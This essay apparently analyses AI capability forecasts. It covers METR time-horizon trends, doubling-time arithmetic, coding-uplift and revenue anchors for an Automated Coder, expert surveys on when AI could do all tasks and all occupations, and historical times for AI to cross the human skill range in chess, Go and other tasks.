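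A larger worry is that the tasks differ from ordinary work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them extremely unrealistic. They require no cooperation, they seldom involve scarce resources, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR itself lists these differences. Witkin also considers the sample of people timed on the tasks small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In the November evaluations, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

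In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates from AI companies' internal records that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Experts in the relevant field can be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR timed, which explains part of the difference but not all of it.

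A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the gap stays constant, a forecaster can add 20 months and otherwise keep the trend. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the trend for real work is also slower. OpenAI's own numbers are less discouraging at lower success rates. From March to October 2026, agents' unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so at these lengths a doubling took less than seven months. OpenAI estimated the task lengths, and the mix of tasks that researchers gave the agents may have changed.

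### From a target length to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which models it includes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. One common explanation for the faster recent trend is the wider use of reinforcement learning. The estimate also depends on the set of tasks. For models since 2023, it was 165 days on METR's older set, and the new set lowered the horizons of some old models while raising those of newer ones.

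Starting from 16 hours, the most that METR considered reliable before November, the waits are as follows:

| Doubling time | To a work-month (167 hours) | To a work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 10 months | 20 months |
| 3.6 months (Faisal's figure) | 12 months | 25 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 15 months | 30 months |
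| 196 days (models since 2019) | 22 months | 45 months |

The work-month is 3.4 doublings away and the work-year is seven, so raising the target from a month to a year adds between ten and 23 months to the forecast, even though the tasks are twelve times as long. If Astra's horizon really is a 40-hour week and doublings take 3.6 months, the work-month would come about seven months after Astra's release in September 2026, and the work-year about 20 months after it.

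On this scale, errors in estimating the current horizon have only a modest effect. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or five months at the four-month rate. As with effective compute, the growth rate matters more. The bottom row of the table is 12 months later than the top row for a work-month and 25 months later for a work-year.

### What a higher success rate costs

Requiring a higher success rate delays the forecast date, just as requiring a longer task does. On METR's fitted curve, the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by log(4)/β doublings. For Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's older suite, the 50% horizon was about 11 times the 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 14 months after the 50% horizon does. On the current suite, the ratio for the same model is six and the delay is ten months.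 For Mythos Preview, a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and Naam's figure of four hours for the 80% horizon imply a delay of at least eight months.

The 50% and 80% horizons may not grow by the same proportion from one model to the next. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was twice GPT-5.2's, but its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer. The intervals are wide enough that this mismatch may be noise. Even so, a forecaster who took the jump at 50% as a sign that an 80% target was much closer could be misled.

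Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, objected in 2025 to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans and to using a 50% success rate as the threshold. He thought METR had assembled the tasks with great care but based the graph on a flawed premise.

Part of METR's reply is that a 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to the next. GPT-5's horizon was around two hours and 17 minutes on the older suite, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can tell these groups apart can rely on the model for some of the work. But running the model again does not help with the tasks it always fails, so a company that wants to replace its staff cannot reach a high success rate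 through repetition alone.

METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the trend at those higher rates.

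Extending the fitted curves gives a rough estimate of the delay at higher reliability levels. By the formula, the 95% horizon is about 2.1 times as many doublings below the 50% horizon as the 80% horizon is, and the 99% horizon is 3.3 times as many. If the 50% horizon is six times the 80% horizon, as for Opus 4.5, 95% comes 22 months after 50%, and 99% comes 34 months after. If it is ten times, as for Opus 4.6, the delays are 28 and 44 months. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of 46 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. The newer model is unlikely to be less reliable on very short tasks, so the curves probably should not be trusted that far out. A forecaster whose target requires 99% reliability should expect a delay of years relative to the 50% trend but cannot say how many.

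### Whether each doubling gets easier

So far every doubling has taken as long as the one before. In the AI Futures Model, a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor relaxes this. At 0.9, each doubling takes 90% as long as the previous one and growth is faster than exponential. At 1.1, each takes 10% longer. If the first doubling takes time *d* and the factor is *r*, then *n* doublings take

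*d* × (1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*)

when *r* is not 1, and *d* × *n* when it is. (The model applies the factor to effective compute, but the arithmetic is the same for calendar time if effective compute grows steadily.) With a first doubling of four months and a start at 16 hours:

| Target horizon | Factor 0.9 | Factor 1.0 | Factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 12 months | 13.5 months | 15 months |
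| Work-year | 21 months | 28 months | 38 months |
| Ten doublings (about eight work-years) | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| No finite length is enough | 40 months | never | never |

Small differences in the factor barely change the forecast for month-long tasks but largely determine it for much longer ones. At 0.9, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. A plain exponential would have completed only its tenth doubling by then.

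There is a serious argument that the time horizon can become infinite, even if this sounds like an artifact of the formula. An AI with all the skills that people use on long projects, including planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them, should be able to finish a project of any length that people can finish. Its time horizon would then have no upper limit. If such a system will exist at some date, the horizon must reach infinity by then. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. A related intuition is that a system that can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one.

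One reply is that the curve could stay exponential until well past the horizon that an Automated Coder needs, so any later change would come too late to matter. Another is that people do not have infinite horizons either. Skilled people fail at some long projects, and if they succeed at half of the year-long ones, a system that exactly matches them has a 50% horizon of one year. METR's scale partly obscures this because its human times come from successful attempts.

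The data do not settle whether the factor is below 1, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. When METR compared curves in March 2025, an exponential fit the series much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Doublings have since become faster, as one would expect if the factor were below 1. But a single switch to a steeper exponential would look much the same over a few years, and many of the newest measurements are the least precise.

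This choice can outweigh everything else in a forecast, so two forecasters who agree on every published measurement can still give dates many years apart. The parameter accounts for the gap between 2028 and 2049 in Kwa's research note for METR, and Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the parameter's value. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a forecast date in December 2025 that switching to a pure exponential delayed by about five years.

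### Which horizon an Automated Coder needs

An Automated Coder has to replace a whole coding staff, but its definition doesn't specify a task length. One could argue for a one-month horizon, because managers already divide most software work into pieces that take a month or less. One could also argue for a year or more, because someone has to choose those pieces and deal with the consequences, and METR's tasks are already divided up. Perhaps no finite horizon on such well-defined tasks would be enough, because a staff's work includes judgment and cooperation that METR's suite doesn't test.

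*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A plain exponential suggests that the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is 70 minutes, just over 12 doublings short of three years. Shortening each doubling to four months brings the date forward by about 18 months, and lowering the requirement to one year brings it forward by another six. The date would then be about September 2029, still more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. Most of that difference presumably comes from his assumption that the doublings speed up.

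If one counts instead from Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon at 80% reliability, and the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a work-month in 22 months and a work-year in 36. Forecasters who disagree about which of these lengths is required would therefore give dates a little over a year apart, which is tolerable. But if no finite horizon is enough, a constant doubling time gives no date, and a forecaster who wants one has to assume faster-than-exponential growth.

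### Coding speed-up and revenue as other anchors

These two problems, the unclear requirement and the dispute over the shape of the trend, led the AI Futures Project to look for other ways to place the Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two in August. Their favorite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the excess over 1:

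wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the excess of uplift over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates imply that the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

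The required level matters much less for uplift than for time horizons. The full AI Futures Model uses an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months. Lifland and colleagues also expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially, but only four or five doublings remain, so the exact shape of the curve can't change the date as much.

Present uplift is the weakest input to Kokotajlo's forecast. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave a geometric mean of 4, which may well be too high. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.2 puts the Automated Coder in spring 2029, and 4 puts it in autumn 2027. The doubling time is also partly a matter of opinion. The Anthropic surveys imply about two months,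 or 3.5 after a correction for Mythos Preview, which was above the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because researchers he respects believe progress is slower.

Even so, uncertainty about today's uplift seems preferable to the uncertainty it replaces, because better studies could measure uplift. No study available now could establish whether an 80% horizon of one year is enough to replace a coding staff.

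The other new anchor is revenue. Customers pay for AI that is useful to them, so revenue reflects usefulness without anyone having to time a task or estimate a speed-up. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already pointed out in April that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue within nine months of its release. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product, and the amount of revenue that corresponds to an Automated Coder is no more obvious than the time horizon that does.

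Lifland and colleagues were surprised that all three anchors gave quite similar dates, and found this somewhat encouraging. It would be more encouraging if separate teams had set the inputs. Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland each weighted the anchors and considered other evidence to forecast when the Automated Coder would be built, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. Their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, respectively. Their 90th percentiles were much further apart, at 2030, 2050 and 2070.

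In November, all three forecasters revised their forecasts again, and they now expect that even the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Since a Superhuman AI Researcher must also qualify as an Automated Coder, their forecasts imply that an Automated Coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too. The largest influence on them was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That estimate measures the speed-up in AI progress as a whole, not just in coding, and it did not require deciding how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to finish.

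## From some tasks to every job

Replacing a company's programmers is a narrower target than replacing everyone who works for pay. For the wider targets, forecasters have no trend like METR's to extend, because no benchmark covers the work of electricians, nurses and managers as well as programmers. Instead, they mostly ask AI researchers, whose answers depend heavily on how the question describes "all work".

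### From 90% of tasks to 99%

In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked the same people when AI would be able to do half of all tasks, then 90%, then 99%. They approached attendees at random at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 completed the survey. The survey defined a task as anything people currently do for pay and a job as a bundle of tasks, so AI could do half of what lawyers do without replacing any lawyers. The AI only had to match a typical human, not be cheaper.

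Respondents gave the number of years until they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each result. For the higher shares they answered twice, once for a collection of specialized systems and once for a single system that could do everything. These are the medians:

| Share of paid tasks | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, many systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
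| 90%, many systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90%, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99%, many systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99%, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

AI systems were forecast to have a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years, so going from 90% to 99% was expected to take as long as reaching 90%.

That looks odd only if one counts shares of all work. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of tasks in 2018, which left 78.5% to people. Going from there to 90% automation shrinks the human share about eightfold, and going from 90% to 99% shrinks it tenfold. If the human share falls by 8 or 9% a year, each step takes about 25 years. (The equally spaced "nines" in Kwa's logistic model have the same logic.)

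Few respondents can have worked this out. The percentages rose from page to page, and someone who had just written 25 years for 90% may simply have doubled it for 99%. The means show a much smaller last step, from 65 years to 78, but the medians are the better guide because a few enormous answers dominate the means. The means even imply that a single system that does 90% of tasks will arrive before a collection of systems that does, which is impossible because the single system would meet both targets.

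The medians for the 99% target may still be slightly too early, because the analysis apparently leaves out fifteen respondents who answered more than 5,000 years, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues took to mean "never". Only six respondents gave that answer for the target of 90% with many systems. Counting the fifteen as the latest answers would move the median to about the 55th percentile of the other answers.

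### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked about two targets, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers all tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers all occupations. The dates below are when the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the target will have been reached.

| Survey taken | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
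|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The dates in the first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The fourth survey's dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey itself, which came out only in September 2026. About 10% of the researchers invited to that survey replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field, and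 nobody knows which bias is larger.

Opinion may also have moved since December 2024. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought such a system already existed and another 44% expected one within five years. The poll is weak evidence of how far an HLMI forecast would have moved, because it was small and asked about a much easier target, with no physical work and no requirement to be cheaper.

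The gap between HLMI and FAOL has roughly halved since 2022, mainly because both are now expected sooner. At the median, FAOL is still about four times as far away as HLMI. The ratio is nearly as large at the early end of the 2023 forecast, where HLMI reached a 10% chance after four years and FAOL after 14. But the gap there is only ten years, so quoting only the medians makes the two forecasts look further apart than they are.

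The FAOL date is also unstable. It shifted later by 28 years between the first two surveys, then earlier by 48 years in about 15 months. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from more venues in 2023, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts cannot measure how much harder FAOL is, since machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that the two questions went to different people, so no individual respondent gave contradictory answers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the topics at random, so a difference this large must come from the questions, not the people.

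News coverage usually reports only the earlier date. *2022 AI expert survey results*, the announcement of that year's survey, acknowledged that its headline figure of 37 years was biased in this way because it left out the answers about FAOL. A forecaster who treats the two questions as measuring the same event should give some weight to both, which gives a median somewhere between 2042 and 2098 in the latest survey.

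### Why the answers differ

One possible explanation is that people think of an occupation as more than a list of tasks. But even if an occupation were only a list, AI would be unable to do most occupations until it could do nearly all tasks. Suppose every job consists of 30 tasks, and the tasks AI can do are scattered among jobs at random. When AI can do 90% of tasks, it can do every task in only 4% of jobs, and when it can do 99% of tasks, it can do every task in 74% of jobs.

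This still doesn't separate HLMI from FAOL, since machines that can do 100% of tasks can also do every job. It would if respondents read "every task" loosely, as nearly every kind of task, and "every occupation" literally. The 2018 conference survey fits that reading. Its median date for 99% of tasks works out to 2068, which is close to the HLMI date from the 2016 survey and far from the FAOL date. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and asked about different levels of performance.

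Question order could encourage such a difference. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked respondents when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and to estimate when that would happen. They therefore reached the FAOL question having already considered and dated a hard case, while the HLMI group was not asked these questions first.

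This seems the most plausible single cause, and it does not obviously discredit the later date. FAOL happens when the last occupation becomes automatable, so respondents should think about that occupation. HLMI respondents should likewise have looked for the hardest task, but may have pictured a generally capable machine instead. A survey could test this by asking a new group to name and date the hardest task before answering about HLMI. If this group put HLMI at the end of the century, 2042 would look like the less considered answer.

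Physical work is another candidate. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people include physical manipulation when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. Yet when the FAOL group named occupations that would be among the last to go, the categories they chose most often were:

- computer and mathematical work (91 answers)
- the sciences (77)
- health care (56)
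- management (49)
- the arts, entertainment and media (39)

Construction and repair are not in the top five. Respondents also expected AI to be able to do most of the individual physical tasks in the survey fairly soon. Of the 39 tasks, six had a median date more than ten years away, and the only manual one was installing the electrical wiring in a new home, at 17 years. The median was 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 for proving publishable theorems, and 27 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. The last is three years longer than the median for HLMI, which again suggests that respondents did not take "every task" literally.

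AI researchers may tend to think their own work is especially hard, and the survey had just reminded them of that work. Still, these answers make it unlikely that concern about robots produced most of the gap. The list gives more support to work with people, such as managing staff or caring for patients, as an explanation.

Two smaller differences probably contributed. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group could allow for wars and other catastrophes. Doing so would delay their dates only slightly unless they thought disruption very likely. For example, if a respondent saw a 10% chance that disruption would stop AI for good, their median date would move only to the 56th percentile of the forecast they would make assuming no disruption. Some of the FAOL group may also have forecast when employers would adopt the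 machines, although AI Impacts told them not to.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, gave later forecasts than those who named a year for a given probability. In 2023, the wait they forecast for HLMI was twice as long. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

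The choice of method cannot explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts used both methods for both targets, but it does make the FAOL date less reliable. Suppose a respondent gives FAOL a 7% chance within ten years, 13% within 20 and 30% within 50. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves, to the three answers, and the fitted curve reaches 50% after about 97 years. The respondent gave no estimate beyond 50 years, so the 97-year figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

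Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment. The 2016 survey illustrates how much those judgments can matter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers for FAOL were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. The combined forecast put the 50% date 120 years away, 20 years later than the median answer.

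The 2023 survey also produced a forecast without asking about the distant future. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But this is an estimate for a typical area, and neither HLMI nor FAOL can be reached until the slowest area reaches human level.

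### What could make the last stretch long

The surveys do not show whether the final stage of automating every job will be short or take many decades. Whatever the respondents had in mind, there are reasons to expect some work to remain unautomated long after the rest.

Physical work is the most obvious example. Language models learned to write from text that people had already put online, but no comparable record exists of the forces and movements involved in wiring a house. Robots can collect such data only in real time or in simulators, which have to model friction, wear and loose fittings accurately. Mistakes also do more damage, because a robot that drills through a water pipe can't discard the failed attempt as a coding agent can.

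An occupation also includes its difficult cases. The survey task was wiring a *new* home, where the plans are available and the walls are open. Electricians also work in old houses with undocumented repairs, and a machine that could wire only new homes would not have automated the occupation. Even someone who expects impressive robot demonstrations soon therefore has reason to forecast FAOL well after the first of them.

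Some of what electricians know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't fully explain it. Tacit knowledge was a major barrier to automation when programmers had to write out every rule. It is a weaker barrier now because models can learn from examples without anyone stating the rules, as they did with grammar. It is still a barrier for tasks where nobody records examples, such as noticing that a patient is more worried than she admits, or knowing which colleague will quietly fix a problem. Companies could record more of these tasks, but workers and customers may object, and the recordings would not always show why people acted as they did.

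Other tasks provide too few examples to train AI systems on, or their results come too late. It may take ten years to learn whether the right research program was funded. A thousand AI systems could make such decisions in parallel, but none would learn from the outcomes any sooner. Human decision-makers face the same delay, so an AI could match them without this feedback if it can apply judgment learned from tasks with faster results. It is still unclear whether AI can do this, and the answer matters more for the last 1% of tasks than for the first 90%.

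Then there is cost. HLMI and FAOL require machines to be cheaper than workers, and the first machine that can do a job may be far more expensive. If it costs *c* times as much as a worker doing the same job, and the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, then

delay = log *c* / log *k*

The table applies this to some illustrative rates:

| How fast the cost falls | Starts at 2 times the worker's cost | 10 times | 100 times |
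|---|---|---|---|
| To a third every year | 8 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| By half every two years | 2 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| By 10% a year | 7 years | 22 years | 44 years |

The cost of running software can plausibly fall as fast as in the top row, since better algorithms and cheaper chips both reduce it. Cost would therefore delay the automation of most remote work by a few years at most. A robot also needs motors, sensors and maintenance. If its cost started at ten times a worker's wage and fell by only 10% a year, cost alone would delay the target by about two decades. Mass production could cut costs much faster, and the comparison also depends on wages, which may rise or fall in the jobs that remain.

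Deployment takes longer still, though it matters only for targets defined by what AI does in the economy. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be *able* to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He calls the further time until AI actually does half of them the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He compares this to the personal computer, which he estimates took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure he considers.

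Other experts expect a slow start. According to Portfolio, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, which is much less than taking over the work done in those hours.

### From automated AI research to everything else

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The 70-year gap between that date and the latest FAOL date is meaningless as an estimate of the wait between automating AI research and automating every job, because the first date comes from a 2026 trend and the second from 2024 survey answers that are hard to interpret. Still, a wait of several decades has serious defenders, including Ege Erdil, who wrote Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*.

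The case starts with AI research being well suited to automation. The work happens on computers, software can score many of the results, and the people building the systems understand the job because they do it themselves. Success there is weak evidence that AI can do nursing or plumbing. Automating the researchers also removes only one constraint on progress, since experiments still need computing power and new skills need data from outside the laboratory. The supply of both grows as the rest of the economy adopts AI and pays for it, which could take decades. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities allows for the same outcome, with AI improving rapidly at optimizing AI while most other work remains unautomated.

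The FAOL respondents of 2023 seem to have expected nearly the reverse of Erdil's order, since they most often placed computer and mathematical work among the last categories to be automated. If they were right, little other work would remain once AI research was automated. Events since then favor Erdil's order. Some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all of their coding to AI, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, although GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. The earlier AI research is automated, the more work remains afterward, and the longer it could take to automate every job.

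The main reply is that nobody should project the remaining work at today's pace. AI systems that can do AI research could also look for training methods that need fewer examples, build better simulators, design robots and lower the cost of running all of them. There could soon be far more of them than there are human robotics engineers. (Tom Davidson's model of the time from 20% to 100% automation is built around this kind of feedback, which begins well before AI can do all of the research.)

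How much this shortens the gap depends on how much of the remaining time is research and how much is waiting. If research would take *R* years at the human pace, AI speeds it up by a factor of *s*, and *W* years go to things that AI cannot hurry, then

gap = *R* / *s* + *W*

If the gap at the human pace were 30 years, with 20 years of research and ten of waiting for trials, factories and data, a tenfold research speed-up would cut it to 12 years and a hundredfold speed-up to just over ten. If the waiting took only two years, the tenfold speed-up would leave a gap of four years. Once research is fast, further speed-ups barely shorten the gap, so the disagreement is mostly about the waiting time, *W*.

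Erdil in effect argues that *W* is large, because computing power and real-world data accumulate slowly. The reply is stronger for remote work, which needs no new machines besides chips and already leaves many digital records. A gap of a few years between automated AI research and AI that can do nearly all remote jobs therefore seems more likely than one of several decades, though a few jobs with slow feedback or missing data could take longer to automate. For physical work, *W* has to include building and testing robots in real homes and hospitals. FAOL requires only that developers could build a good and cheap enough machine for each job. Replacing the workers also requires factories to produce those machines in large numbers, and could take decades even if the research takes almost no time.

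## How fast AI has crossed the range of human skill

Many targets are defined by human performance, such as that of the median worker or a company's best researcher. The time AI takes to get from one such level to another depends partly on the width of the human range, which runs from a beginner or median person to the best human at a task. AI has already crossed that range in several games and tests, so forecasters can check how long it took.

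### Whether the human range is narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that people picture intelligence on too narrow a scale, running from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because they deal only with other people. On a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and possible machines, the two men are very close together. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Yudkowsky attributes Einstein's advantage to minor genetic differences.

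Nick Bostrom used a similar chart in *Superintelligence* (2014). Many readers concluded that machines would take a long time to match a dull person and very little time to get from there to a brilliant one. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which AI matches an average person on January 1, 2040 and Einstein the next day. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* points out that machines would then not spend years being employable but mediocre, though it goes on to reject the argument.

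The weak step in the argument is the inference that AI will cross the range of human skill quickly because human brains are similar. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide when measured by performance instead of anatomy. It cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, though their bodies are built almost the same way. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* adds that on many tasks the median practitioner is close to a beginner in skill.

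AI Impacts does not conclude from this that AI will cross the range slowly. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people's brains would differ in performance whether the design was easy or hard to improve. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but an engineer learns little from that about how to make it better. The differences between people are therefore poor evidence of whether AI will cross the range quickly or slowly.

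How large a gap in intelligence appears also depends on how it is measured. Alexander considers the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five points against two). *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, notes that talk of exponentially growing intelligence assumes that intelligences can be ranked on a single line. Forecasters can avoid these problems by taking one task at a time and counting the years AI took to cross the human range.

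### Crossing times in games and tests

Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa and Aysja Johnson did this for AI Impacts, mostly in 2020:

| Task | First attempt to beginner level | Beginner level | Top human level | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | under 10 years | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | under 19 years | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
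| StarCraft | about 0 years | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 20 years |
| ImageNet image recognition | over 14 years | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
| Diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy | | 1996 (just below expert) | 2016 | 20 years |

Some of the start and end dates are more certain than others. Chess has the best scale, the Elo rating, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes 800 as a beginner's rating, and dates the first program at that level from a chart whose sources Grace could not find. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, above any human rating before or since. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating. Ending the crossing at that match instead would shorten it to 40 years.

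AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program of unclear strength that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. It ends with Chinook winning the world title in 1994, when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six draws. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early programs, which seldom played in tournaments. It ends with AlphaGo's victory over the top-ranked player in May 2017.

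Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the start of the crossing from conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. He dates the end from AlphaStar's win over a professional who had placed about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so AI had not necessarily passed the best human by then.

In the ImageNet test, the test-taker makes five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases its beginner level on five people who tried the test, whose median score was 81% correct. The top level is 94.9% correct (a 5.1% error rate), scored by one person who had practiced on a few hundred images.

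The medical case, detecting diabetic retinopathy, has no beginner level. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that the first automated system detected 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy eyes, while ophthalmologists averaged 82% and 95%. Google's 2016 system reached 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson says the crossing took about ten years, but the dates given are 20 years apart.

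### Why the times differ so much

Part of the difference comes from the width of the range. In chess, the gap between a beginner and the highest-rated human corresponds to odds of about 160,000 to one under the Elo formula. On ImageNet, human error rates range from 19% to 5%, which is less than two halvings. The best chess players are the most successful of millions, many of whom trained from childhood, whereas hardly anyone practices labeling photographs. If a few thousand people dedicated themselves to competing on ImageNet, the top human score would probably be higher and AI would probably have taken longer to cross the range. On other tasks, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes, researchers have tested machines only against experts, so nobody can say when AI passed the beginners.

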